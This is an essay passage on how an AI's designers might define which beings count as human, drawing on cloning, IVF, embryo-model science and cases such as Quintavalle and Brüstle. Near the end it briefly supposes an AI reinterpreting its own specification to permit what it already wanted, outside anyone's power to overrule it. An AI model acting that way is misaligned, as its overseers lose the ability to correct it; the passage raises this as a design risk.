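The rule handles several cases that the genetic rules could not. HeLa cells add nobody to the set because they come from Henrietta Lacks by ordinary cell division, which is not a way of having children. A transplanted kidney adds nobody either, and a child with 47 chromosomes counts as human just as clearly as one with 46. But most molar pregnancies start when a human sperm enters a human egg, so a rule based on fertilisation includes them unless it also specifies what fertilisation must produce. Counting fertilisations also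 gives one person for a pair of identical twins and two for a chimera, as predicted in the 2015 reply.

### Where the starting set ends

Without a starting set, the recursion never admits anyone, because each person's membership depends on that of their parents. But there was no first human from whom to start. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a similar puzzle about mammals, which he credited to David Sanford. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals. Some mammal must therefore have had a mother that was not a mammal, which contradicts the first premise.

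Starting with everyone alive on a recent date avoids the puzzle but leaves some cases unclear. Some pregnancies, including molar ones, are under way on that date, and freezers contain embryos and the sperm of men who have already died. If the starting set includes only the living, a child later conceived with a dead man's sperm has only one parent who counts as human, so the rule excludes the child.

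Requiring only one human parent would include that child, but it would also include the offspring of a human and anything a laboratory managed to cross with one. If every later generation also had one non-human parent, the human share of the ancestry would be 1/2ⁿ after *n* generations. After ten generations it would be below one in a thousand, and the offspring would still count as human under the rule.

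Requiring two human parents causes the opposite problem, because exclusion is inherited. If someone had applied the rule 60,000 years ago, initially counting only modern humans as human, it would have excluded the child of a modern human and a Neanderthal and all that child's descendants, who include nearly everyone alive today.

### What "natural" leaves out

The 2015 definition admitted descendants by "the natural process". If this means sexual intercourse, it excludes Louise Brown and the more than ten million people born since 1978 through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). It also excludes their children, and the effect grows quickly. Let *e* be the share of births in each generation that come about by an unapproved process, and suppose people choose partners without regard to the rule. If *hₙ* is the share of the population that still counts as human after *n* generations, then

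*hₙ₊₁* = (1 − *e*) × *hₙ*²,

because both parents must qualify and the birth must too. Starting from *h₀* = 1, this gives *hₙ* = (1 − *e*) to the power (2ⁿ − 1). IVF accounts for about 3 per cent of births in the United Kingdom. With *e* = 0.03, 81 per cent of people still qualify after three generations, 39 per cent after five and 2 per cent after seven. In roughly two centuries the rule would disown almost everybody, although 97 per cent of births in every generation had been natural.

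Accepting any union of egg and sperm would again include people conceived by IVF. Gene editing is a harder case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The twins came from human eggs and sperm, but the 2015 definition would probably exclude them because it had constraints against tampering. Those constraints were meant to stop an AI or a government from engineering descendants who want whatever is easiest to supply, but they would also deny protection to two children because of something an adult did to them. A designer might reasonably protect the welfare of all edited people and consider tampering only when deciding whose wishes steer the AI.

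The phrase "two humans" also causes trouble, because a child can have DNA from three people. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move a woman's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg, or an embryo made from one, so that her child does not inherit her faulty mitochondria. Pattinson and Kind (2017) note in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* that in 2015 the United Kingdom became the first country to legislate for the technique. A team in Newcastle reported the first eight British births in 2025.

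If a rule allows some genetic editing in each generation, small changes can add up. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA. If the rule allowed 100,000 edited letters per generation, a lineage could accumulate that many changes in 350 generations without breaking it. Those remote descendants might still deserve an AI's service however odd they looked, just as biologists count birds as dinosaurs because of their ancestry. But they might also have lost everything that made their ancestors worth serving, and ancestry alone does not distinguish the two outcomes.

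### How nuclear transfer broke the definition

All of this assumes that new human beings start with fertilisation, but mammals can also be produced by cloning, as Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was. Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland removed the nucleus from one sheep's egg and used an electric pulse to fuse the egg with a cell from another sheep's mammary gland. Chemical signals then started the egg dividing. No sperm was needed, because the mammary cell already had both sets of chromosomes. Pattinson and Kind report that 277 attempts led to one birth, and that by 2017 scientists had cloned more than twenty species of mammal and derived stem cells from cloned human embryos.

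Pattinson and Kind show from the original paper on nuclear transfer that the whole donor cell went into the egg, carrying some of the donor's mitochondria with it, and not an isolated nucleus as most textbooks say. The technique's name is therefore slightly misleading. *Genetic parenthood and causation* calls a clone a "nearly identical genetic copy", reasoning that its mitochondria come from the egg and not from the donor of the nucleus. A clone may have mitochondria from both, so the conclusion is sounder than the reason given for it.

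A recursive definition, which counts the children of humans as human, is difficult to apply to a clone because it is hard to say who the clone's parents are. The clone's nuclear DNA comes from one person, who got it from two parents by fertilisation, so genetically the clone resembles that person's identical twin, born a generation later. A designer who includes identical twins, one of whom exists only because an embryo split, needs a reason to exclude the clone. Cloning itself would be an odd reason, because a cloned person might be indistinguishable from someone conceived in the usual way.

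The philosopher Monika Piotrowska describes how definitions of the embryo changed in response, in *Avoiding the potentiality trap*. Lawmakers and ethicists had used a backward-looking approach that appealed to the act of fertilisation, and it worked fairly well until the 1990s. Cloning then showed that fertilisation was not necessary. In 1998 James Thomson's group isolated human embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 Kazutoshi Takahashi and colleagues reprogrammed ordinary body cells to behave like them. In Piotrowska's telling, this ended the hope of finding anything special about embryonic cells in their origins. Several countries turned to forward-looking definitions, which ask what a cell can become. Dutch and Belgian law, for example, define an embryo by its capacity to develop into a human being. (Piotrowska thinks that this approach fails as well.)

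The history is persuasive about cloning but less so about stem cells. Piotrowska concedes in a note that nobody has tested whether human stem cells could grow into a human being, so their discovery did not by itself produce a person whom the old definition excluded.

Countries could also accept more kinds of origin instead of defining an embryo by what it could become. *Re-defining the human embryo* (De Miguel Beriain, Rueda and Villalba, 2024) says that cloning left lawmakers with two options: to hold that Dolly the sheep never arose from an embryo, or to accept origins other than fertilisation. The US Congress had already accepted other origins in 1996, in a funding law known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment. It covers any organism derived by fertilisation, parthenogenesis (the division of an egg without sperm), cloning "or any other means" from human gametes or body cells. The phrase "any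 other means" includes processes not yet invented, but it also stops the definition from distinguishing between processes. Whether something derived from human cells is covered therefore depends on whether it is an "organism", a word the amendment does not define.

### The Quintavalle case

When Dolly was born, British law defined an embryo by fertilisation and had no such catch-all. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 followed a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. It required anyone who created or used a human embryo outside the body to hold a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Section 1 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Section 3 barred the HFEA from licensing the replacement of the nucleus of an embryo's cell, a form of cloning that Parliament already knew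 about.

In 1997 the government's lawyers advised that the Act covered cloned embryos because a court would look to its purpose. Ministers therefore planned to let scientists clone embryos for stem cell research under licence. The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed all destruction of embryos, went to court through its leader, Bruno Quintavalle, to argue that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. A win would leave them with no legal protection, but the group hoped this would force Parliament to act and that it would ban cloning outright.

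On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with Quintavalle in the High Court. The case note *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* summarises his ruling that a cloned embryo could not be an embryo "where fertilisation is complete" because it had not undergone fertilisation. Both sides accepted that "embryo" was the natural word for it, but the ruling allowed anyone in Britain to clone one without a licence, for research or to make a baby.

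The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 18 January 2002. According to *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, the judges were prepared to adopt a "strained" reading if it was still viable and plainly necessary to stop the Act's clear purpose from failing. Lord Phillips therefore added words to the definition, so that an embryo was a live human embryo where, *if it is produced by fertilisation*, fertilisation is complete.

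The insertion left gaps elsewhere in the Act. Researchers could not keep an embryo for more than 14 days, but the 14 days were counted from when the gametes (the egg and sperm) were mixed, which does not happen in cloning. The Act required consent from the people who supplied the gametes, but not from someone whose skin cell was used to clone them. Lord Phillips thought the gaps had little practical importance or that the HFEA could close them through its licence conditions.

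Five judges in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the result on 13 March 2003. *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* reports that Lord Bingham reached this conclusion without reading extra words into the Act. He reasoned that Parliament had passed the Act to protect live human embryos outside the body, and that the phrase about fertilisation specified when that protection began, not how an embryo had to be made. Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because it did not know that they were possible. Lord Steyn added that courts should normally treat a statute as "always speaking" and apply it to present-day conditions.

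Quintavalle also argued that if the Act did cover cloning, its ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus prohibited it. Lord Bingham rejected this on the wording, because in Dolly's case the nucleus came out of an unfertilised egg, and there was no embryo until the new nucleus went in.

### Interpreting the Act or rewriting it

The judges had read one provision loosely and another strictly, and both choices favoured the government. *Never mind the law on cloning*, on the news and comment site BioNews, admitted that this looked contradictory but argued that both readings fitted Parliament's aims. Parliament had wanted to prevent cloned babies, but it had also allowed scientists to create embryos for research.

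Quintavalle's reply, which BioNews published as *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, attacked Lord Bingham's premise about what Parliament knew. He wrote that nuclear replacement appears in the Warnock report of 1984 and in the debates on the Act, and that Parliament had made one form of it a crime. If he was right, Parliament chose the word "fertilisation" with cloning in mind. The ban is weak evidence for this because it concerned changing the nucleus of an embryo that already existed, and Parliament could have known about that without foreseeing an embryo created without fertilisation. Quintavalle's conclusion also fits poorly with his reading of the definition, since a Parliament determined to stop cloning would be unlikely to leave cloned embryos outside every control in the Act.

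A more general criticism is that the judges did Parliament's job. Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, explains that it is partly luck whether a statute's words cover an invention its drafters did not know about. Judges may then be tempted to *strain* the meaning, or go further and *recast* the statute, treating it as if it were worded differently. Kelly's leading example is a 1981 decision that the Lords relied on in *Quintavalle*. Parliament had legalised abortion when a doctor terminated the pregnancy, but in practice nurses gave a later drug treatment under a doctor's direction. A bare majority of the Lords held the nurses' work lawful, which one dissenter called "redrafting with a vengeance".

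Recasting has drawbacks even when the outcome is sensible. Kelly points out that people plan by what a law appears to mean, and that court rulings almost always apply retroactively. A scientist who cloned an embryo without a licence in December 2001, relying on the High Court's ruling, would have learned in January that the Act had covered the work all along.

English courts may not ask what Parliament would have said if it had foreseen cloning. Emily Jackson, writing in BioNews as a law lecturer and member of the HFEA, described how the Lords tried to stay within that limit by reasoning instead that Parliament had not been distinguishing between ways of making embryos. Pattinson and Kind say that most academic commentators were unconvinced. They would have gone further and read "fertilisation" and "gamete" broadly enough to include the joining of an egg with a body cell. This reading closes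 the gaps over consent and the 14-day limit, but it requires calling a skin cell a gamete.

Readers can reasonably disagree about whether the definition covers a clone. Pattinson and Kind had 16- and 17-year-olds argue an adapted version of the case, and the five students who played the judges split four to one on the question.

### What Parliament did in 2001 and 2008

Eleven days after the High Court's ruling, the government took a short Bill through all its stages in the House of Lords in one day, without waiting for the appeals. It became the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The maximum sentence was ten years in prison. In the official record of the debate, Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001), the minister explained that the Bill avoided the word "cloning" because it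 meant different things to different people. A ban on everything except fertilisation would also cover techniques not yet invented.

Members of both Houses immediately saw that the Bill did not cover a cloned embryo placed in an animal, an artificial womb or a man, and that it left research on cloned embryos unregulated. Hardly anyone pursued a worse problem with the definition of "embryo". A member of the Commons asked whether the word had the same definition as in the 1990 Act, and Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill* records the minister's answer that it did. On the High Court's reading of that definition, every embryo was a product of fertilisation. An embryo created *otherwise* than by fertilisation was therefore a contradiction, and no one could ever commit the new crime. The ban made sense only if a court gave "embryo" its ordinary meaning.

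After 2003 the difficulty lay in defining "human" rather than "fertilisation". In November 2006 two British teams applied to put human nuclei into emptied animal eggs. The HFEA's advisers thought the results would count as human embryos because they had a full human genome, apart from the animal mitochondria. But the HFEA also asked whether such an embryo could ever be viable, a test it took from a remark by Lord Millett in *Quintavalle*. The Select Committee on Science and Technology objected in its *Fifth Report* (2007) that nobody could establish viability without implanting the embryo in a woman, which was illegal. An embryo that failed the test would also be unregulated. The HFEA postponed its decision until after a public consultation, and the committee criticised it for not consulting when the researchers first announced their plans.

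In 2008 Parliament redefined an embryo in British law as simply a live human embryo, including an egg undergoing fertilisation "or any other process" that can result in one. Mixtures of human and animal material have a separate category. Parliament also added a much narrower category, the *permitted embryo*, which a clinic may place in a woman. Both gametes must come from human ovaries or testes, and their DNA must be unaltered, with an exception for mitochondrial disease. The ban on cloned babies now relies on this category and has replaced the 2001 Act. Lawmakers thus still use origin to decide what people may create, but have largely stopped using it to decide what the law protects.

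### What the repair depended on

The courts could extend the definition to cloned embryos because they knew its purpose. The Warnock report had said that human embryos should have a special status, though not that of a child or adult, and the Act strictly controlled their creation and use. Leaving cloned embryos uncontrolled would have defeated that purpose on almost any reading. The purpose gave much less guidance on human–animal embryos, about which the Act's drafters had no view.

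An AI's designers could write down their purpose too, and they would have to say more than "serve humans". If they chose the starting set and the approved processes to pick out beings with interests, the AI should extend the rule to a cloned child. If they chose them to keep control in the hands of people whom no one has engineered, it should be more cautious about doing so. Without a stated purpose, an AI that meets a clone can only apply the rule literally or guess what its designers intended.

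In *Quintavalle*, everyone also obeyed the courts' interpretation of the law. The government lost in one court and won in two others, and Parliament could have overruled all of them. An AI that interprets its own specification by its purpose has Lord Bingham's powers, but no Parliament can overrule it. The criticisms of recasting apply to it with more force, since it might claim to find a purpose that permits what it was already inclined to do. Designers can assign interpretation to an outside body, but the AI must then report doubtful cases honestly and accept the body's answers. Someone must also have a reason to bring a case. Cloned embryos could not sue, and a court considered their status only because a campaign group wanted them to lose their protection.

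Correcting the definition also took time. Sixteen months passed between the High Court's ruling and the Lords', and eleven years between the announcement of Dolly and the new definition. The delay did little harm because no one could yet clone a human baby. An AI making millions of decisions a day could do a great deal of harm in that time. The 2001 Act suggests a partial answer, to forbid the gravest and least reversible step at once and debate the definition afterwards. A designer could likewise have the AI do nothing irreversible to a being whose status is under review.

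### Eggs from skin cells

The 2008 wording may not last as long as the 1990 wording did. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University, led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov, reported making human eggs from skin cells. As in cloning, the researchers put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg whose own nucleus had been removed. A skin cell has 46 chromosomes, but an egg to be fertilised needs 23, so the team induced the egg to expel about half of them, in a process they called mitomeiosis. Sperm supplied the other set. The team made 82 eggs this way. About 9 per cent of the fertilised ones reached the blastocyst stage, and the team stopped the experiment at six days. The eggs had discarded chromosomes more or less at random, so the embryos had the wrong combinations and could not have developed normally.

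This is nuclear transfer followed by fertilisation, and rules that used to give the same result give different ones here. The 1990 definition would cover the embryo even on the High Court's reading. The 2001 ban would not have prohibited implanting it, because fertilisation had taken place. The 2008 Act does prohibit it, because the egg's nuclear DNA has been altered.

In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan turned cells from male mice into eggs, and 630 embryos produced seven pups with two genetic fathers. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues describe mice made from two eggs and no sperm, after researchers edited one egg to imitate the chemical marks on a father's DNA. If such methods come to work in people, an egg and a sperm will no longer have to come from a woman and a man. One person might supply both, so anyone writing a rule that requires two human parents would have to decide whether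 the same person can count twice.

They could also allow descent without birth. A laboratory could make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them with those of another embryo, and repeat the process with the resulting embryo. Each embryo would be the child of two members of the set, though none of its recent ancestors had been born. If one cycle took six months, twenty generations would take ten years instead of about five hundred, and the 350 generations that separated an edited lineage from its starting point would take 175 years instead of nearly nine thousand.

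### The errors of a descent rule

People would struggle to notice many of the errors, because a cloned adult's body and behaviour might not reveal how the adult began. The AI would depend on records, which a clinic could falsify or lose. An excluded clone could protest, but an AI that followed the last clause of the recursion would have no reason to listen.

Wrongly excluding someone does severe harm because it also excludes all their descendants. Mistaken inclusion does less harm when the AI only protects welfare, but a rule that accepts any fertilisation as human origin would still protect a hydatidiform mole, a nonviable growth from abnormal fertilisation, against the woman carrying it.

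The rule could be abused both to add members and to exclude them. Laboratory-made gametes would let anyone with a few cells and enough equipment produce thousands of beings who satisfy it. Someone who wanted to disqualify a rival would only need to find, or invent, one ancestor who did not qualify.

The rule's main strength is that it is easy to correct. If the approved list leaves out IVF, one amendment restores everyone conceived by IVF and all their descendants, provided that somebody still has the authority to make it. Deleting the final clause would reduce the need for such amendments, because descent from humans would be enough for inclusion but not required for it. A clone or an upload could then qualify on some other ground.

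## The potential to develop into a human being

Under a rule about potential, *X* is in the group if *X* can develop into a human being, regardless of how *X* began, which is what matters under a rule about origin. The potential rule includes a cloned embryo and excludes a complete mole, while a fertilisation rule gets both wrong. It also fits a common intuition that an embryo matters more than a skin cell because of what the embryo can become. However, which entities the rule includes depends heavily on what "can" means.

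### Three readings of "can"

Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond integration*, find three accounts of developmental potential in the ethical literature, which they call possibility, probability and predisposition. They also find traces of all three in official guidance.

On the *possibility* account, an entity has potential if some achievable set of circumstances would turn it into a human being. An entity either has this potential or doesn't, but which is true depends on the circumstances as much as on the entity. Luijkx and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher John Lizza, in which powdered orange juice becomes juice with water, poison with water and arsenic, or a cake with flour, eggs and yeast. An embryo kept in a laboratory past the stage at which it could implant has no potential on this account, because nobody can yet grow a baby outside a womb.

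On the *probability* account, potential comes in degrees, and researchers estimate it from what has happened to similar entities. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a third of fertilised eggs develop beyond the third week. In the United States, the live birth rate is 54.5 per cent when a clinic transfers a single embryo to a patient under 35. In the Dolly experiment the success rate was about 0.4 per cent, so a cut-off of 1 per cent would have excluded the embryo that became Dolly. These figures should not be put into the inequality for doubtful cases, which uses the probability that an embryo already matters rather than the probability that it will become a person.

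The *predisposition* account treats potential as a power that an entity already has, even if the entity never uses it. An acorn can become food or compost, but only if something else acts on it. It becomes an oak through its own growth and remains the same individual. Aristotelian philosophers call its potential to be food *passive* and its potential to be an oak *active*. An embryo needs a womb, but the philosopher Jason Eberl compares the womb to an astronaut's spacesuit, which supports abilities that the wearer already has.

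Suppose a couple has frozen an embryo and decided never to use it. On the possibility account, it has potential as long as some woman could carry it. On the probability account it has almost none, and on the predisposition account it has as much as any other healthy embryo. An AI instructed to protect whatever "has the potential to become a human being" could not tell from those words which account its designers meant.

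### How Australia built a two-part definition

The NHMRC's working party in Australia combined potential with origin in its definition of an embryo, after testing possible definitions on difficult cases. Identical twins share a genome, so a unique genome could not be a requirement. Placental cells carry the new individual's genome but cannot grow into an organism, so having the genome was not enough. Chimeras showed that one embryo could have two genomes. Chromosome errors were harder to classify. An embryo with Down syndrome may reach birth and intuitively counted as an embryo, but in a "blighted ovum" a pregnancy begins and no embryo forms. Molar pregnancies were also doubtful cases, and the working party observed that people do not generally regard them as embryos.

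Laboratory techniques then made it hard to treat fertilisation as a requirement. Cloning had produced healthy animals, so a cloned human embryo might well develop too. In another technique, researchers took the few healthy cells left in several IVF embryos that had stopped growing and combined them in an empty egg coat, where they grew into a blastocyst. The blastocyst itself had not been formed by fertilisation, and its cells could come from several sets of parents, but in theory it might become a baby.

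An opposite case is *altered nuclear transfer*, which researchers have tested in mice. They disable a gene that the outer layer of the blastocyst needs, then clone the altered cell. The clone yields stem cells but cannot implant in a uterus. Supporters hoped this would answer the ethical objections to cloning human embryos for their stem cells.

The working party settled on a discrete entity, less than eight weeks old, that arises in one of two ways:

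(a) from the first cell division, once a human sperm has completely fertilised a human egg; or

(b) from any other process that starts organised development, if the entity has a human nuclear genome, altered or not, and could develop at least as far as the primitive streak stage.

Clause (a) follows common usage, and it starts at the first division because that is observable. Clause (b) was needed because of cloned embryos and the mixture of rescued cells. It requires potential, which excludes altered clones, and refers only to the *nuclear* genome so that it includes clones made with an animal's egg, whose mitochondria are not human. The working party left the status of parthenotes open until there was more evidence. It thought human ones unlikely to get past a few divisions, because a sperm normally supplies a structure that the egg uses in dividing.

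The working party also admitted the anomaly that, if two entities are identical and neither can develop, the one that came from fertilisation is an embryo and the artificial one is not. The definition may also separate two kinds of mole whose tissue pathologists cannot tell apart by appearance. A two-parent mole follows an ordinary fertilisation, so clause (a) makes it an embryo. A mole from an egg without chromosomes arguably falls under clause (b), because the parents' chromosomes never combine, and it would then not count as an embryo because it lacks the potential to develop into a human being.

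The Australian Parliament later wrote the definition into its law on embryo research. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* (Holm, 2025) quotes the definition from that law.

### Parthenotes before the European Court of Justice

The question the Australians left open reached the European Union's highest court twice. A 1998 EU directive forbids patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos but does not define an embryo. Oliver Brüstle, a German scientist, held a patent on immature nerve cells grown from embryonic stem cells, which might one day treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace asked the German courts to annul the patent, and those courts asked the European court what the directive meant.

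In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "human embryo" broadly because the directive was meant to protect human dignity. The term covered fertilised eggs, cloned embryos and parthenotes, because each was "capable of commencing the process of development of a human being". "Commencing" was a poor choice of word, because a parthenote starts developing as an embryo does but, as far as anyone knew, could never complete that development.

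International Stem Cell Corporation, a Californian company, wanted British patents on stem cells and artificial corneas made from parthenotes. The British patent office refused in 2012, relying on the Brüstle ruling, and the company appealed. By then there was evidence that human parthenotes grow for about five days, to the blastocyst stage, and no further. The High Court in London doubted that the European judges had meant their ruling to cover an organism that stops developing so early, and asked them whether it did.

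In *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an unfertilised egg does not count as a human embryo merely because it has started to develop. It counts only if it has "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being", which national courts must decide from current scientific knowledge. The judges explained that in 2011 they had relied on written submissions that parthenotes did have that capacity. Minssen and Nordberg (2015), in *The Evolution of the CJEU's Case Law on Stem Cell Patents*, remark that the court stopped short of admitting that it had misunderstood the science.

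For three years, European patent law treated parthenotes as human embryos because of a factual mistake. One argument for using potential as a criterion is that such a mistake can be discovered, since a claim about what an entity can become can be tested against evidence in a way that a stipulation about its origin cannot.

The ruling dealt only with unfertilised eggs and left in place an asymmetry like the Australian one. How far the asymmetry extends depends on one word. In the English text of the 2011 judgment, a fertilised egg counts as an embryo *if* its fertilisation is such as to start the development of a human being. The 2014 judgment restates this with *since* instead of *if*. A two-parent mole might fall outside the definition under the earlier wording, but under the later wording every fertilised egg is an embryo.

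Minssen and Nordberg welcomed the result but complained that the judges gave no guidance on how to test for an inherent capacity. Courts in different countries might reach different conclusions about the same cells. They also regretted that the court did not reconsider cloned embryos, some of which may lack the capacity too.

### Mice with two mothers or two fathers

The word "inherent" was supposed to distinguish what a parthenote can do on its own from what scientists might enable it to do. The company had amended its patent claims to exclude further genetic manipulation, and the judges limited their ruling to the parthenote in itself. Both precautions were sensible because such manipulation works in mice.

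A mammalian parthenote dies because all its chromosomes carry a mother's imprinting marks, the opposite of the problem in a complete mole. But imprinting involves relatively few regions of the genome, and researchers can alter them. In 2004 Tomohiro Kono's group in Tokyo combined the chromosomes of two mouse eggs. One set came from an immature egg that had not yet acquired most of the maternal marks, taken from a mouse that lacked a stretch of imprinted DNA. That set functioned enough like a sperm's for a few pups to be born, and one of them, Kaguya, grew up and had pups of her own.

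Mice with two fathers were harder to produce. A team in Beijing led by Wei Li and Qi Zhou produced some in 2018, but they died within about two days. In 2025 the team reported that changes to 20 imprinted regions had allowed some to reach adulthood, though they were sterile. An embryo with two sets of paternal chromosomes has the same imbalance as a complete mole, so scientists have produced living mice from the same genetic starting point as a mole.

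It is hard to say which of these changes add a capacity from outside. In 2022 Yanchang Wei's group in Shanghai raised a mouse to adulthood from a single unfertilised egg by changing chemical marks at seven regions of its DNA without altering the sequence. A lawyer could argue that this was a manipulated parthenote and so outside the 2014 ruling. But cloning replaces an egg's entire nucleus, and the judges treated that as simply how a cloned embryo is made.

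Assessing the egg's potential at a specified time would remove much of the confusion. Once the marks have changed, the egg either can or cannot develop without further alteration. On this approach, an ordinary human parthenote has no inherent capacity to develop into a human being, and a successfully altered one would have it once the alteration was complete.

Inherent capacity is still hard to judge when an embryo gets help after it has formed. In 2024 Chinese researchers reported a healthy cloned rhesus monkey. The outer layer of a cloned monkey embryo, which forms the placenta, tends to be defective, so the researchers had moved a clone's inner cells into the outer layer of an embryo made by fertilisation. If the borrowed layer is only external support, the inner cells had the capacity all along. If it is a missing part of the organism, they acquired the capacity when the researchers supplied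 it. Embryologists can describe the procedure fully without choosing between these interpretations, but an AI that protects only entities with an inherent capacity would have to choose.

### Embryo models in three countries

Parthenotes begin as eggs, but embryo models begin as *pluripotent* stem cells, which can produce every tissue of the adult body. A *gastruloid* imitates the stage at which the body plan appears but lacks the tissues that would become the placenta and membranes. A *blastoid* resembles a blastocyst and contains all of its cell types. Laboratories can make such models in large numbers, which is useful because clinics donate few human embryos for research and many countries forbid growing them for more than 14 days.

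In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, divided embryo models into two classes. *Integrated* models contained the relevant embryonic and supporting tissues and might realistically go on developing as a whole. *Non-integrated* models copied only part of an embryo and needed less scrutiny. This division used a model's tissues as a proxy for its potential, but the proxy soon proved poor because some models formed intricate, organised structures without cell types that the guidelines had treated as essential. In its 2025 update, the society replaced the two classes with a single category.

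Having all the right tissues does not guarantee development either. Luijkx and colleagues report that no embryo model from any species has produced offspring, even after researchers transferred animal embryo models to a womb. The legal status of a blastoid nevertheless differs from country to country.

| Country | Legal definition of an embryo | A blastoid today | A blastoid with proven full potential |
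|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Fertilised egg, or other organised entity with the potential to reach the primitive streak stage | An embryo, if it counts as an intact conceptus | An embryo |
| Netherlands | Cell or group of cells with the capacity to develop into a human being | Outside the law according to Luijkx and colleagues; plausibly covered according to Holm | An embryo |
| United Kingdom | "A live human embryo" | Outside embryo regulation | Advisers disagree |

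The Australian and Dutch definitions both refer to potential, but Australia requires less of it and accepts weaker evidence. Under official Australian guidance, an embryo model is an embryo if it is organised and has the potential to develop the full set of embryonic and supporting parts, even if it never forms a primitive streak. In the Netherlands, a model must have the potential to develop into a human being, and nobody has shown that any model can. By Luijkx and colleagues' interpretation, a model whose potential is unknown is not an embryo under the Dutch statute or in Dutch practice. Dutch advisers want the law to cover complete models explicitly and have called them "non-conventional embryos".

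In Britain, the disagreement is about future embryo models that could develop fully in a womb. The code of practice for embryo models states that scientists should treat a model as an embryo, and no longer as a model, if it is very likely to be able to do so. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, would keep separate rules for models and embryos even if the two became indistinguishable. French advisers go further and think a model cannot in essence be an embryo, because it comes from stem cells and scientists make it for research. This makes origin a criterion again. Holm objects that a similar proposal by the lawyer Emma Cave treats two indistinguishable things differently. Cave's approach is easier to administer, but it would be hard to defend to a child who began as a blastoid.

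### A test that nobody may run

Transferring a human blastoid to a womb is the only experiment that could settle whether it can become a baby. Expert bodies recommend prohibiting this because of the risk of serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

Nicolas Rivron, who makes blastoids in Vienna, proposed a framework with four colleagues in 2023. As Holm reports it, they define an embryo biologically as human cells with the active potential to form a foetus. For legal purposes they prefer a wider description: a group of human cells, together with whatever performs the functions of the supporting tissues and the womb, that could in combination form a foetus. They use two "tipping points" to judge when a model counts as an embryo: the model develops in the laboratory as an embryo does, and similar models made from animal cells grow into live and fertile animals.

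The Nuffield Council describes equivalence of this kind as passing a "Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. Blastoids already do well on some measures, such as their ratio of outer to inner cells, which is about 0.5, compared with more than 0.45 in a healthy human blastocyst. However, they vary more in size, measuring 150 to 300 micrometres across, while blastocysts measure 150 to 200, and nobody knows how their oxygen consumption compares. Stem cells also tend to lose their parental imprints during long periods in culture, which may cause the same sort of failure that stops parthenotes and moles from developing.

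Comparing blastoids with real embryos also has limits. Nearly half of the embryos that clinics judge good enough to transfer to younger patients do not lead to a birth, so embryologists are far from sure what a promising embryo looks like. A blastoid could match real embryos on every available measure and still lack something that nobody has thought to measure.

Holm doubts that tipping points can work at all. By the time scientists see a model develop exactly as an embryo does, they have already made what the rule was meant to stop them from making. Evidence from animals gives a warning only if the animal model is always ahead of the human one, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Models also change constantly. Some changes leave a model essentially the same, but others, such as replacing a blastoid's outer layer, may change its potential entirely, and nobody knows beforehand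 which changes will do so.

Whether Holm's objection about timing holds depends on what the rule is for. If the aim is never to create an unrecognised embryo, evidence that appears only once the first one exists is too late. If the aim is to treat such beings properly once they exist, the evidence comes too late for the first few but in time for later ones. Under the legal definition that Rivron and colleagues suggest, the same blastoid might not be an embryo in a plain dish but become one when a technician moves it onto a good enough imitation of the womb lining.

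Rivron has since co-authored the white paper by Martinez Arias and colleagues, which uses a more traditional definition of an embryo as what follows fertilisation "or an equivalent process", such as cloning. Under this definition, whether a blastoid could ever qualify would depend on how broadly one reads "equivalent".

### The argument from potential

So far potential has served to sort entities. To justify protecting them, one has to show why potential should matter morally, and the traditional attempt to do so is the *argument from potential*. Combining Holm's account with that of Luijkx and colleagues gives roughly these steps:

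1. Adult human beings have full moral status, including a right not to be killed.
2. A human embryo has an active, inherent potential to become an adult human being.
3. The embryo and that adult are the same individual.
4. An individual with this potential already has the moral status that it would have as an adult.
5. Therefore the embryo has full moral status.

Few people dispute the first premise. The third is harder to defend because an embryo may split into twins, and neither twin can then be identical to the original embryo. Some versions of the argument don't rely on identity and require only that the embryo could become some human being or other.

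The fourth premise is the most morally significant. Its defenders hold that "person", like "human being", applies to an individual for as long as it exists, whereas "teenager" applies for only a few years. Holm thinks it would be odd if killing someone were permissible one day and forbidden the next because a phase had begun. But moral status may grow by degrees. Luijkx and colleagues describe accounts on which an embryo gains some status whenever it acquires the physical basis for a new capacity, such as sentience.

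A familiar objection is that having the potential to acquire a right is different from having it. The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that Prince Charles was a potential king but did not have the rights of a king. The objection seems decisive about who should give an AI instructions, since nobody proposes that an AI take instructions from an embryo. It is less decisive about protection from being killed, because an heir who dies young also loses the chance to become king.

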